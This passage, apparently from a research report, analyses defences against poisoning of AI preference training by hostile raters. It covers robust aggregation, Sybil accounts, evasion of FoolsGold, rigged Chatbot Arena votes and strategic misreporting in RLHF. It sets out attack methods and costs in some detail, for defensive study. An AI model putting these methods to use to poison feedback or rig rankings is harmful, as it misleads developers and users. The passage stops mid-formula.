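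Two differences between workers and raters weaken the case for the mean. First, raters write the prompts, which is more like choosing the inputs than changing the labels, so the developer would still have to clip long gradients to keep A small. Second, Peng and colleagues give every worker the same number of examples, while raters can submit different numbers of ratings. If the developer averaged over ratings instead of accounts, δ would be the hostile share of the ratings, which a few very active accounts could raise.

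### Ten workers, one poisoned

Peng and colleagues trained image classifiers on handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10) using ten workers, one of them poisoned. In one attack, the poisoned worker relabelled class 0 as class 9, class 1 as class 8 and so on. In another, it gave each image the label with the lowest probability under the current model. The researchers divided the data among the workers at random, somewhat unevenly, or with one class per worker.

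For softmax regression on the digits, the mean did worst when the data were divided at random, although every rule stayed fairly close to the accuracy without an attack. When the data were somewhat uneven, FABA and LFighter did best. LFighter is a defence that groups similar gradients and deletes the smaller, denser groups. When each worker had only one class, accuracy dropped sharply under every rule, and the mean did best.

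The results for neural networks were similar. When the researchers divided the data at random, nearly all the rules did well, including the mean. When they divided the photographs somewhat unevenly, the mean did about as well as FABA and LFighter, and the trimmed mean did worst. When each worker had only one class, the mean was again the best, and the trimmed mean failed.

The trimmed mean probably failed because, for each weight, it deletes the largest and smallest proposed changes. With one class per worker, usually only the worker with the sevens pushes the score for "seven" up, while the others push it down. The trimmed mean therefore tends to delete the only update from which the model could learn to recognise a seven.

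Another test helps separate the effects of disagreement and attack. The researchers trained a two-layer network on the digits at six levels of unevenness, with the poisoned worker flipping anywhere from none to all of its labels. At the most uneven level, the mean was always the best rule, even when the worker flipped no labels. There was no attack in that case, so the mean must have done better because the robust rules were losing honest data. At the next most uneven level, the mean was best until the worker flipped every label.

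An assistant's users are probably less divided than workers with one digit each, but some groups may be in a similar position. For example, people who use an assistant in a small language may be the only ones whose ratings affect the weights that matter for that language. A trimmed mean over all accounts could discard their updates to those weights, and these users would have no easy way to find out.

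Peng and colleagues recommend the mean when data differ enough between participants, or when poisoned labels shift the gradients no more than honest disagreement does. Their experiments are limited evidence about an assistant, because the models were small image classifiers and the attacks aimed to lower overall accuracy. A campaign to change one answer could succeed while overall accuracy stayed the same.

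### A limit for every rule

Honest disagreement limits what any rule can achieve, including the mean. In their 2022 paper on personalised learning, Farhadkhani and colleagues compare the shared model with the average of the models that honest users would prefer. They ask whether an algorithm can keep the distance between the two below some constant C times the largest distance between any two honest users' preferred models. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee this with

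$$C<\frac{f}{n-f}$$

and that no value of C is possible once half the users are hostile. With 100 users, C is at least 0.01 if one is hostile, 0.11 if ten are, and 0.67 if 40 are.

The reasoning is the same as for the minimum κ. The algorithm can't distinguish f honest users who want a different model from f hostile ones. If it excludes these f users when they are honest and the hostile users are in the larger group, its result differs from the honest users' average by f/(n − f) times the distance between the two groups.

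The limit applies even to attackers who can only supply data, because Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that bad data and invented updates are equivalent. It also holds however much data each honest user provides, so asking the same people for more ratings can't lower it, though recruiting more honest people can.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues use a closely related result to argue that large models trained on users' data can't be both highly accurate and secure. Training needs the average of many users' gradients, they argue, so secure training is at least as hard as securely estimating an average. If every user's update has a length of at most Δ, no rule can guarantee an error below

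$$\frac{f}{n-f}\,\Delta$$

They expect Δ to grow with the square root of the number of weights. With a trillion weights and one hostile user in a thousand, the squared error would then be about a million.

A squared error of a million is a distance of 1,000, which is only 0.1% of the longest possible update, because Δ in this example is a million. The fraction would be the same for a model with one weight. Δ also doesn't have to grow with the model. The developer can clip every account's update to a length of 1, which limits the error to about 0.001 however many weights the model has.

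Clipping also makes the plain mean hard to improve on. If no update is longer than 1, the mean is at most 2f/n from the honest average, which is less than twice the smallest worst-case error any rule can achieve. A more elaborate rule could therefore reduce the worst-case error by less than half, unless the developer knew that honest users agreed more closely than clipping alone guarantees.

Still, a limit of 0.001 may be large compared with what honest users contribute. If a million accounts each send an update of length 1 in unrelated directions, their average has a length of only 0.001. One thousand hostile accounts pushing in the same direction could shift the average by as much. The argument in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* is more convincing when it rests on how little honest users' ratings have in common rather than on the size of the model.

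These theorems show that some combination of honest and hostile users defeats any rule, but not that the users of a real assistant are anywhere near that combination. They are therefore not enough to support the broader conclusion of El-Mhamdi and colleagues, who call the hope of fixing large models after release with possibly fake user feedback "a very dangerous illusion".

### Outliers and minorities

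Farhadkhani and colleagues raise an ethical objection to discarding outliers. In content moderation, for example, genuine users disagree about which words are abusive, and there may be no correct answer to check their reports against. Removing unusual reports could therefore mean ignoring a minority's views. It also does little to expose attackers, who can claim to hold the views they submitted.

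*On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models*, by some of the same researchers, gives reasons not to trust everything that real users contribute. Many real people write abuse and misinformation, and disinformation campaigns encourage this by liking and sharing posts that serve their aims. A developer who kept every sincere rating would therefore still be training on some ratings that a campaign had influenced. The paper also warns that amplifying the most popular views would make important but neglected subjects even less visible.

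The developer can't settle this dispute from the updates alone. In the example with ten accounts, the attacker's −1 is identical to the three honest ones, so a rule that removed it would also remove them. The developer can only choose which error to risk. The plain mean preserves the minority's influence but lets the attacker move the result by 0.13, while the median eliminates the influence of both.

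The choice is fairly easy when a few accounts approve code that skips a security check, because they have a weak claim to influence what everyone else receives, even if they are sincere. A sincere minority has a much stronger claim on a political or religious question, where the median is also easier to flip because honest users are divided. A developer could use different rules for the two kinds of question, but would have to read the conversations to tell them apart.

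The word "error" also implies that the honest average is the right answer. If six users disagree with three, a majority vote would favor the six, as the median does, and many people would find that fair. Averages across users can hide a minority too. OpenAI tests candidate models partly on aggregate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and such a total can rise while one group of users becomes less satisfied.

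These comparisons all assume that hostile accounts are a minority. El-Mhamdi and colleagues doubt this will last, because generative AI makes it much easier to run fake accounts and produce convincing activity for them. If the attackers in the example added three more accounts, they and the three people who sincerely agreed with them would outvote the honest majority of six.

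## Counting participants when accounts are cheap

An attacker who needs three more accounts to flip a median can often create them. In a feedback system, the guarantees for robust aggregation are stated in terms of accounts, so they limit what one person can do only if that person can't easily open more.

### Entities and identities

John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) explains why this is so hard to prevent. It distinguishes entities, the actual people or machines, from identities, the names under which they appear. A computer system can observe only identities. If no trusted authority certifies that each identity belongs to a different entity, the system's only options are to set a task that one entity couldn't do twice at once, such as solving a computational puzzle within a time limit, or to let identities it has already accepted vouch for new ones.

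Neither puzzles nor vouching works well. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can solve ten puzzles in the time allowed and pass as ten participants. If the puzzles are given at different times, the attacker can reuse the same computer for each one and pass as any number of participants. And if a newcomer can join once q participants vouch for it, q hostile identities can admit any number of false ones.

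Douceur also shows that if each attacker can run g identities, a system that tolerates a hostile share φ of identities tolerates only a share φ/g of hostile entities. A rule that withstands 10% hostile accounts therefore withstands about 1% hostile people when each attacker can run ten accounts.

An assistant's developer issues the accounts, so it could act as the central authority missing from the peer-to-peer networks Douceur had in mind. But issuing an account doesn't ensure that its owner has no others. If sign-up requires an email address and a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs), one person can pass repeatedly, because people don't have to sign up at the same time. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* later counted some eleven approaches and concluded that there was no general solution.

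### Reducing the weight of accounts that look alike

A developer who can't tell who owns an account may still notice that several accounts behave alike. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) used this idea to build FoolsGold, a defence that gives less weight to participants whose updates are similar. Krum, by contrast, keeps the update with the closest neighbours, which helps Sybil accounts because their updates are close to one another.

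The server adds up each participant's updates over all rounds so far. For every pair of participants, it computes the cosine similarity of the two totals, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite. A participant's weight is 1 minus their highest similarity to anyone else. The server rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, then pushes each weight towards 0 or 1.

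Suppose two Sybils have a similarity of 0.98 to each other, and an honest participant has a similarity of 0.4 to both. The Sybils get a weight of 0.02. The honest participant would get 0.6, but FoolsGold lowers the similarity score of anyone who resembles a more suspicious participant. It multiplies the 0.4 by 0.4/0.98, which gives 0.16 and raises the weight to 0.84. After rescaling, the honest participant has a weight of 1 and each Sybil 0.024. At that weight, 42 Sybils would still match one honest participant, but the final step reduces each Sybil's weight to exactly 0.

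In a test on handwritten digits, FoolsGold stopped 990 Sybils from making the model read 1s as 7s, with only ten honest participants. Multi-Krum failed once more than a third of the participants were hostile. Larger groups of Sybils are easier for FoolsGold to detect because there are more matching updates to compare. It did worst against a lone attacker, whose updates match no one else's. Fung and colleagues therefore suggest combining it with a rule such as Multi-Krum, and in their test the combination stopped a group of five Sybils and a lone attacker at the same time.

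Sybils that know how FoolsGold works can evade it. Each one tracks its similarity to the others and sends a poisoned update only when that similarity is low. Otherwise, it sends harmless noise. With a similarity threshold of 0.01, the attacker needed at least ten Sybils for every honest participant whose data opposed the attack, compared with just over one against plain averaging.

The method also scales badly. With 20,000 participants there are about 200 million pairs to compare, and *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that the server also needs a lot of memory. The server must see every individual update, so it can't use secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that hides those updates from it.

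For a system that learns from ratings, the biggest problem with FoolsGold is probably that it penalizes honest users who agree. With the standard settings, if at least one participant resembles nobody, anyone with a similarity above about 0.62 to some other participant loses all influence. FoolsGold makes an allowance for participants who resemble a more suspicious one, but this doesn't help two honest people who resemble each other, because neither is more suspicious. When six honest users and four others rate the same answer, as in the earlier example, every account exactly matches another, so FoolsGold would reduce all ten weights to zero and have nothing left to rescale.

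Fung and colleagues' results are more encouraging than that example. Even when the honest participants all had the same mix of images, random batches made their updates differ, and the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time. But in a test on network intrusion records, FoolsGold wrongly penalised an honest participant for resembling the attacker. Updates from people who all reject the same false claim could easily be more alike than updates from people with similar photo collections.

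### A majority on one topic

Fung and colleagues also ran an experiment without any defence. Ten honest participants each held images of a single digit, and Sybils joined with 1s labelled as 7s. One Sybil made the model classify 35.9% of the 1s as 7s, and two raised that to 96.2%. Two Sybils were only 17% of the participants, but they outnumbered the honest participants who had 1s by two to one.

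The same thing can happen on a much larger scale with ratings. Suppose an assistant has 1,000,000 users, of whom 20,000 leave ratings and 500 rate answers on one topic. A campaign adds 600 accounts that rate only this topic. These accounts make up 2.9% of all raters but 55% of raters on the topic.

Suppose also that the topic depends on one weight. The 500 honest raters push it by +1, the campaign pushes it by −1, and the other 19,500 raters don't affect it. The table gives the result for this campaign and for a smaller one with 400 accounts.

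| Rule | 600 hostile accounts | 400 hostile accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean over all raters | −0.005 | 0.005 |
| Median over all raters | 0 | 0 |
| Plain mean over the topic's raters | −0.09 | 0.11 |
| Median over the topic's raters | −1 | 1 |

The median over all raters stops the campaign because it discards the input of everyone who rated the topic, including the 500 honest users. The plain mean moves slightly in the campaign's direction, and the next training step can move it further.

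A guarantee that covers all raters is little help here. With 600 hostile accounts among 20,600, κ is at least 0.031, so no rule can guarantee an error below about 0.18 standard deviations of the honest updates. For this weight that is 0.027, which is larger than the honest average of 0.025, so even the best possible guarantee allows the result to have the wrong sign. The hostile share is small, at 2.9%, but most of the honest participants counted have no opinion on the topic.

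The developer could instead aggregate the ratings for each topic separately. This works well against the smaller campaign, where the median restores the full honest result. Against 600 accounts it makes matters worse, because the median becomes exactly the result the campaign wants. Even then, the developer can see how few accounts a topic's result depends on, and can leave the topic out of training or pay experts to judge it.

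The developer also has to decide how narrowly to define each topic. A broad topic can hide the fact that attackers hold a majority in one part of it, but a narrow topic may have only ten honest raters, whom eleven accounts can outnumber. If a topic has no honest raters, comparing participants cannot help. Fung and colleagues rule this out by assuming that every class appears in at least one honest participant's data.

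### One person or 600

The 600 hostile ratings could come from one person who rated 600 answers, one person with 600 accounts, or 600 people who agreed on a plan. The ratings might look identical, but the developer needs a different remedy for each.

Averaging by account reduces an attack from a single account, like Hillel and colleagues', to one vote against 500. A limit per account doesn't help if one person runs 600 accounts, and the developer has to discover that the same person controls them. If 600 people each rate one answer under their own names, there are no false identities to discover.

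Some of those people may have a good reason to act together. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) examines how large a group must be before its members can change what an algorithm learns by altering their data in a coordinated way. Its main example is freelancers on online job platforms, where algorithms rank and classify workers and a single worker has almost no influence on the result.

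In their simplest strategy, members add a rare signal to their data, such as an unusual symbol in a CV, and attach the label they want the model to associate with it. Suppose the firm's classifier always gives the label that is most common among matching examples. The group makes up a share α of the data, and a share ξ of everyone else's data also contains the signal. Let Δ be the largest margin, between 0 and 1, by which another label beats the group's label in that other data. When the signal is added to ordinary inputs, the classifier then gives the group's label in at least this proportion of cases:

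$$1-\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Delta\,\xi$$

If 0.1% of other people's data contains the signal, always with a different label from the group's, a group that supplies 1% of the data succeeds at least 90% of the time. If only 0.001% contains the signal, a group that supplies 0.01% succeeds as often. When the signal has only one form, the group only has to outnumber the people who use it with an opposing label, as the 600 accounts outnumbered the 500.

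Hardt and colleagues tested this on almost 30,000 CVs from a platform for freelancers, training a language model more than 2,000 times to tag them with ten skills. The group achieved near-perfect success with fewer than 100 altered CVs when its members could change both text and label. When they could change only the text, the group needed a few hundred. Randomising some of the other labels made the group's task easier, because the remaining data then conflicted less with the altered CVs.

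The CV experiment shows that the number of people who use a signal can matter more than the size of the dataset. But raters have less control than the freelancers did, because the model writes the answers, so the experiment doesn't establish that 100 raters could change an assistant.

*Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) finds that a group's success grows in steps, because non-members' data resists each form of the signal to a different degree. A campaign might likewise succeed on some phrasings of a question before others. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025) considers several groups at once, where the outcome also depends on how much their aims agree.

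*Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) studies differential privacy, a training method that limits each example's influence and adds random noise. This method makes collective action harder and, unlike most defences, also improves privacy. But noise that keeps a small campaign from influencing the model will do the same to a small group of honest users.

### Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena

The best measurements of what it takes to rig people's judgements of AI answers come from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models. A user writes a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better answer. The site fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes to give each language model a score.

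To rig the ranking, an attacker has to know which model wrote which answer. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found that a simple classifier based on word counts could usually recognise a chosen model with over 95% accuracy. They then simulated attacks using about 1.7 million real votes. In the table, interactions are all the prompts the attacker sends, and votes are those the attacker casts after recognising the target model.

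| Change in rank | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The attacker needs so many interactions because the site picks the models at random, and the target appears in only about one pair in 60. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to use the other pairs too. The site calculates all the scores jointly, so a vote between two other models can also help the target, for example by lowering a rival's score. With 20,000 rigged votes, about 1.2% of the total, this method raised the target by about ten places on average, compared with four when the attacker voted only on pairs that included the target. The target still rose five or six places when it never appeared in a pair.

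Min and colleagues tested three countermeasures. Suspending users who cast the same vote many times in a row removed 80% of the gain from one simple strategy, but an attacker can avoid this by voting at random when the target is absent. A statistical test for unusual voters caught more, but when the attacker cast about 20% of votes normally, detection fell to 20% and the attack lost less than 15% of its effect. Discarding votes that contradicted the models' past results still left a gain of six or seven places, and would also discard honest votes for a lower-ranked model that gave the better answer.

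Huang and colleagues calculate an attack's cost by adding the price of the accounts, the price of each action and the one-off cost of training the classifier. With no defences, the only cost that matters is the classifier, which was $440. They estimate that if the site refused repeated prompts, each action would cost about $2.20, because the attacker would have to train a classifier for each new prompt. Moving a model from fifth to fourth place would then cost about $40,000. These estimates may be too high, since Min and colleagues' classifier also worked on prompts it hadn't seen in training.

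A campaign can also move a ranking with honest votes. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, took 100,000 votes from the same site, now called LMArena, and added votes on prompts in a language that suited the target model. They copied the added votes from real ones, so each was a sincere judgement. Adding votes on Hungarian prompts raised one model from 33rd to 18th place, and as few as 500 added prompts could change some models' ranks. The researchers suggest grouping the prompts and giving every group equal weight. This would stop Hungarian prompts from dominating the score when many are added, but it would also give a group with five voters as much influence as one with 5,000, which makes small groups an easy target.

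These were all simulations, and in January 2025 Chatbot Arena said it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking. Leaderboards also differ from training. On a leaderboard, each model has a single score, and the attacker knows the formula and can watch the result. In training, a rating changes many weights at once, and its effect on any particular answer is hard to predict.

Honest votes also dilute rigged ones more reliably on a leaderboard. Fleisig and colleagues found that the number of rigged votes an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset. That makes sense because all the votes affect the same scores, which isn't true of the ratings an assistant learns from.

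### Remedies and their privacy costs

The simplest remedy is to cap ratings per account, which limits the influence of a single very active account. Huang and colleagues suggest basing the cap on the behaviour of ordinary users, for instance at the median, though a median cap would also restrict the more active half of honest users. The developer has to keep ratings linked to accounts long enough to count them, but can then delete the links and keep only the counts, which reveal little. A cap per topic would do more against a local majority, but the developer would need a record of the subjects each person rates, which may include health, religion or politics.

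Identity checks make extra accounts harder to create. A phone number is harder to get than an email address, and an official document is harder still. Fung and colleagues nevertheless assume that attackers can get past such checks by creating false accounts or taking over real ones. Checking documents also greatly reduces privacy, because the developer could connect a user's legal name to their private conversations. An outside service could reduce this problem by checking the document and issuing an anonymous token, but the developer would have to trust that service to issue only one per person.

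Checks can also drive honest people away. Huang and colleagues warn that users may behave differently once they lose their anonymity. If half of the 500 honest raters on a sensitive topic stopped rating, the campaign would need 251 accounts instead of 501 for a majority.

Random assignment prevents the campaign from choosing what to rate. The developer asks 50,000 randomly chosen users to judge an answer about the topic, instead of waiting for ratings on it. If 2% of honest users reply and every campaign member does, about 1,000 honest users and 30 campaign members take part. The campaign's share on the topic falls from 55% to 2.9%, even if its 600 members are all real people. Chatbot Arena assigns models at random but lets users choose the prompts, which is why the Hungarian prompts worked.

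Random assignment shows prompts to strangers. If the prompts come from real conversations, removing names may not hide who wrote them, so it would be safer for the developer to write its own. These strangers may also know less about the subject than people who would have asked about it themselves.

The main remedy for one person with many accounts is to detect synchronised behaviour. The developer can look for accounts that open at the same time, share a network address or rate the same unusual answers. This requires more data than the other methods, because the developer has to store each account's history and compare it with everyone else's. The comparison shows which users resemble one another, so it could reveal political or religious groups that have nothing to do with a coordinated campaign.

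Mistakes are also common when campaigns are small. Huang and colleagues' test for unusual voters wrongly flags about 1% of ordinary voters by design. Among 20,000 honest raters that would be 200 people, so even if the test caught all 600 campaign accounts, a quarter of the accounts it flagged would be honest. The 500 honest users on the topic could be especially likely to be flagged, particularly if they all came to it after reading the same news story. Their account records might then look much like the campaign's, and the developer would have to judge what the raters were approving.

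## Aggregating preferences instead of updates

The developer could estimate what each rater wants by fitting a reward function to that person's choices, then take the median or trimmed mean of the reward functions instead of the gradients. People with the same tastes can produce very different gradients if they rated different things, but with enough ratings from each, their reward functions would be much the same. To fit them, the developer would have to keep ratings linked to accounts, or at least to groups of accounts.

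This approach borrows from social choice theory, which studies how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Researchers in that field worry less about saboteurs than about participants who misreport what they want to get more of it. They call a rule strategyproof if no participant can gain by misreporting.

### Why pooled ratings reward a false vote

Ordinary preference tuning pools everyone's choices. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell found that this implicitly ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule in which each voter gives an answer one point for every other answer they rank below it. An and Du (2026) include this result in their review of the field, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*.

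When a developer fits a Bradley–Terry model to score each answer, the best fit makes the answer's predicted number of wins equal to its actual number. If every pair comes up equally often, an answer's number of wins equals its Borda points, and the answer with the most wins gets the highest score.

Suppose five raters compare answers A, B and C in pairs. Three prefer A to B and B to C. The other two prefer B to A and A to C.

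| | Wins for A | Wins for B | Wins for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes honestly | 8 | 7 | 0 |
| B's two supporters vote for C over A | 6 | 7 | 2 |

Each of B's supporters changes one of their three votes, and B overtakes A. The fitted scores now give B a 58% chance of beating A, although A still wins three of the five votes comparing A and B directly.

The false votes only help the raters who cast them if the developer uses the scores to pick the best answer. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, study a model that instead answers at random, in proportion to the fitted probabilities. They prove that, on average, this model benefits each person as much as one that picks one of a question's raters at random and follows their choice. Pooling is strategyproof for this model if raters always choose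 the answer they prefer and the model later faces the same mix of questions.

In the example, say B is worth 1 to its supporters, A is worth 0.5 and C is worth nothing. Their false votes gain them 0.09 on questions where the model chooses between A and B. But the model now sometimes picks C, which loses them 0.29 on the other questions. Tuning a language model to score well pushes it towards the highest-scoring answer, so in practice false votes may still benefit them.

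Even a strategyproof pool gives way to a local majority, like the 600 campaign accounts that outnumbered 500 honest raters on one topic.

### The median of reward functions

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that a single rater can manipulate two methods that already account for differences between raters. One of them adds up the raters' reward functions and chooses whatever scores highest.

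In their example, rater 1 cares only about one feature of an answer and rater 2 only about another. Answer a has 0.5 of each feature, while answer b has 0.75 of the first and none of the second. If both raters report honestly, a wins 1 to 0.75, and each rater gets 0.5. If rater 1 pretends to dislike the second feature as much as they like the first, a's total falls to 0.5 and b wins. Rater 1 now gets 0.75 and rater 2 gets nothing.

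In a much more damaging example, one rater falsely claims to care only about a feature that nobody values. The method then chooses an answer that is slightly better for that rater and almost worthless to everyone else.

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a median instead. They assume k raters, each of whom compares m pairs of answers. Rater i's reward for an answer y to a prompt x is

$$r_i(x,y)=\theta_i\cdot\phi(x,y)$$

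where φ lists d fixed features of the answer and θᵢ lists the weights that rater i gives them. The developer finds the weights $\hat\theta_i$ that make the rater's choices most probable, known as the maximum-likelihood estimate or MLE. Since this estimate is uncertain, the developer keeps a whole set of plausible weights around it:

$$C_i=\{\theta:(\theta-\hat\theta_i)^\top\Sigma_i(\theta-\hat\theta_i)\le s^2\},\qquad s\approx\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/p)}{m}}$$

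The matrix Σᵢ is the average of $vv^\top$ over the rater's pairs, where v is the difference between the two answers' features. This matrix makes the set narrow for features that the rater's pairs tested often and wide for the rest. The number p is the accepted risk that some rater's true weights lie outside their set.

Next, the developer picks one list of weights from each rater's set and takes the median of each weight. Doing this for every possible combination of picks gives a set $\mathcal C$ of possible medians. The developer then chooses the model π with the best worst case, which means the highest value of

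$$\min_{\theta\in\mathcal C}\ \theta\cdot\bar\phi(\pi)$$

where $\bar\phi(\pi)$ is the average of the features in the answers that π gives. Kleine Buening and colleagues call the method Pessimistic Median of MLEs.

The median makes exaggeration useless, as it does with gradients. The method also assumes that the model can vary each feature independently, so the best model has as much as possible of any feature with a positive median weight and as little as possible of the others. Only the sign of the median matters, and no single rater can change that sign in their favour by lying.

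With answers a and b, however, the model can't vary the features independently, because more of one means less of the other. The assumption is also doubtful for an assistant, since a more detailed answer is usually longer.

If the developer knew everyone's weights exactly, the method would be fully strategyproof under this assumption. Because the developer has to estimate them, a rater may gain a little by lying. With probability at least 1 − p, the gain is no more than

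$$c\,\kappa_i\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(k/p)}{m}}$$

Here c is a constant, and κᵢ measures how poorly rater i's comparisons cover the features a model might use. The limit falls as raters compare more pairs.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also claim that with enough raters, and enough comparisons from each, the chosen model approaches the best possible average reward. Their proof relies on the median and mean of the raters' weights converging as the number of raters grows. That happens when preferences spread evenly around the mean, but not in general, so the dispute about outliers applies to reward functions as well as gradients. If six users slightly want longer answers (0.1) and three strongly want shorter ones (−1), the mean is −0.27 and the median is 0.1. The method would lengthen the answers, and adding more users in the same proportions would not change that.

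### The price of being strategyproof

Without the assumption about independent features, full protection against lying can be very expensive. Let Jᵢ(π) be the average reward that rater i gets from model π. Kleine Buening and colleagues define welfare as the average over raters:

$$W(\pi)=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}J_i(\pi)$$

They prove that in the worst case, a strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare.

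The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about elections. If at least three options can win, the only strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance is a dictatorship, which always picks the same voter's favourite. If chance is allowed, the rule can also pick a dictator at random or choose between two options fixed in advance.

Suppose ten raters each have a different favourite answer, worth 1 to them and almost nothing to the others, and share a second choice worth 0.99 to each of them. A dictatorship, which always picks one particular rater's favourite, gives an average reward of about 0.1, compared with 0.99 for the shared second choice. With 100 raters, it gives about 0.01. A rule that chooses between two fixed answers does no better, because when there are many possible answers, the shared second choice is usually not one of the two.

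Real preferences may be much less awkward than this. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested random dictatorship on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, self-driving car dilemmas and chatbot answers. The method lost only a limited share of the best possible welfare. They also prove that taking a separate majority vote on each pair of answers is strategyproof in their setting, because with only two options, a false vote can only help the one the voter likes less.

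### From one liar to a coalition

The guarantee for the pessimistic median limits what one rater can gain by lying while the others' reports stay fixed. It holds even if those other reports are false, so a single member of a campaign can't gain much by lying instead of reporting truthfully. Kleine Buening and colleagues don't prove any guarantee for several raters who change their reports together.

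A coalition can beat the median even when the developer knows everyone's reported weights exactly. In the following example, the model can set each of two features to any value from −1 to 1.

| Rater | Weight on feature 1 | Weight on feature 2 | Reward if all are honest | Reward if 1 and 2 collude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1 | −2 | 2 |
| 2 | −1 | 3 | −2 | 2 |
| 3 | −3 | −3 | 6 | −6 |

With honest reports, both medians are −1 and the model sets both features to −1. Raters 1 and 2 then agree to each claim a weight of 1 on the feature they slightly dislike. Both medians rise to 1, and both raters gain at rater 3's expense. If rater 1 lied alone, only feature 2 would go up, and rater 1's reward would fall to −4.

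Protecting against coalitions is hard in general, even in problems simpler than training a model. *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (2026) considers rules that combine people's preferred intervals into one. It proves that no such rule can at once treat everyone alike, take every chance to make people better off, and prevent every coalition from gaining by lying.

*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) does set a limit for a whole group, though a loose one. It studies a method that aims to give each answer a probability in line with the share of people who favour it. A group that makes up a share w of the population can't raise the probability of its favourite answer above (1 + w)/2 by misreporting. A group of 10% could therefore raise that probability to at most 55%.

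Members of a campaign may also sincerely want the model to repeat a claim, in which case a strategyproof rule will count their preferences like anyone else's. The rule doesn't prevent one person from using Sybil accounts either, and a median of reward functions fails against a hostile majority just as a median of gradients does.

### Deleting the comparisons that could do the most harm

A developer that can't link ratings to people could still apply a robust rule to individual comparisons. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) applies such a rule to DPO. It assumes that an attacker has flipped at most K of N choices, and that the developer knows K but not which choices were flipped.

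The defence builds on an earlier result by the same researchers, that flipping a choice shifts the gradient by β times the difference between the two answers' directions. In a simplified model with fixed features, the length of the shift doesn't depend on which answer won or how far training has gone, so the developer can calculate before training how much harm flipping each comparison could do.

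Trim-K deletes the K comparisons with the highest scores on this measure, whether or not they look suspicious. Soft-Trim-K keeps them but gives them less weight. Both have regularised versions, which add a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

Let s₁ be the highest score, s₂ the next highest and so on. Yang and colleagues prove that Trim-K's gradient stays within this distance of the gradient that plain DPO would have on clean data:

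$$\frac{s_1+\dots+s_K+K\,s_{K+1}}{N}+\frac{K\,s_{K+1}}{N-K}$$

The first fraction limits the error from deleting good data, and the second limits the harm from flips that survive the trimming. But with plain DPO, which has no defence, K flips can move the gradient by at most (s₁ + … + s_K)/N, which is never more than the limit for Trim-K. If 1,000 comparisons all have the same score s and the attacker flips 100, the limit is 0.1s for plain DPO and 0.31s for Trim-K. The formula therefore can't show that trimming helps, though the actual errors may be much smaller than the limits.

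The researchers tested the methods on 160,000 comparisons from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset, with 30% of the choices flipped. The table gives the KL divergence between each model's preferences and those of a model trained on clean data, where 0 means no difference.

| Method | Random flips | Flips of the highest-scoring pairs | Flips aimed at a target model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
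| Regularised DPO | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Regularised Trim-K | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| NR-DPO, designed for random errors | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO, designed for shifts in the data | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |

Trim-K's best result came against an attack that flipped exactly the comparisons Trim-K deletes. Against the targeted attack, which is closer to what a campaign would want, it deleted only 42% of the flipped choices and did worse than plain DPO. Regularisation helped much more than trimming against this attack. NR-DPO was the best method against random mistakes and the worst against the targeted attack, so a method that protects well against careless raters can work poorly against coordinated ones.

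The guarantee holds only if K is at least the true number of flips, which a developer wouldn't normally know. Yang and colleagues varied K while keeping the true share of flips at 20%. Trim-K generally got worse as K rose. Its regularised version beat plain DPO at every value they tried, even when K was far too low.

They call 30% a severe stress test. When they reduced the attack to 5% on three datasets, every regularised method moved the model further from the clean one than plain DPO did. A campaign would probably supply well under 5% of a large product's ratings, so these defences could easily do more harm than the campaign.

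These experiments used fixed features and, in one extension, a very small neural network, not a whole language model. The scoring rule also seems poorly suited to planted facts, because a true answer and a false one may differ by a single word. Their features could then be nearly identical, and their score too low for Trim-K to delete them.

### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, aggregates ratings at very large scale. Contributors write short notes that correct or explain a post, and other contributors rate them. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) dates the current approach to 28 February 2022, when the platform replaced a simple majority with a "bridging" algorithm. A note now needs support from people who usually disagree with each other.

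The algorithm predicts the rating that user u gives to note n, where 1 means helpful, 0.5 somewhat helpful and 0 not helpful. Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the formula as

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

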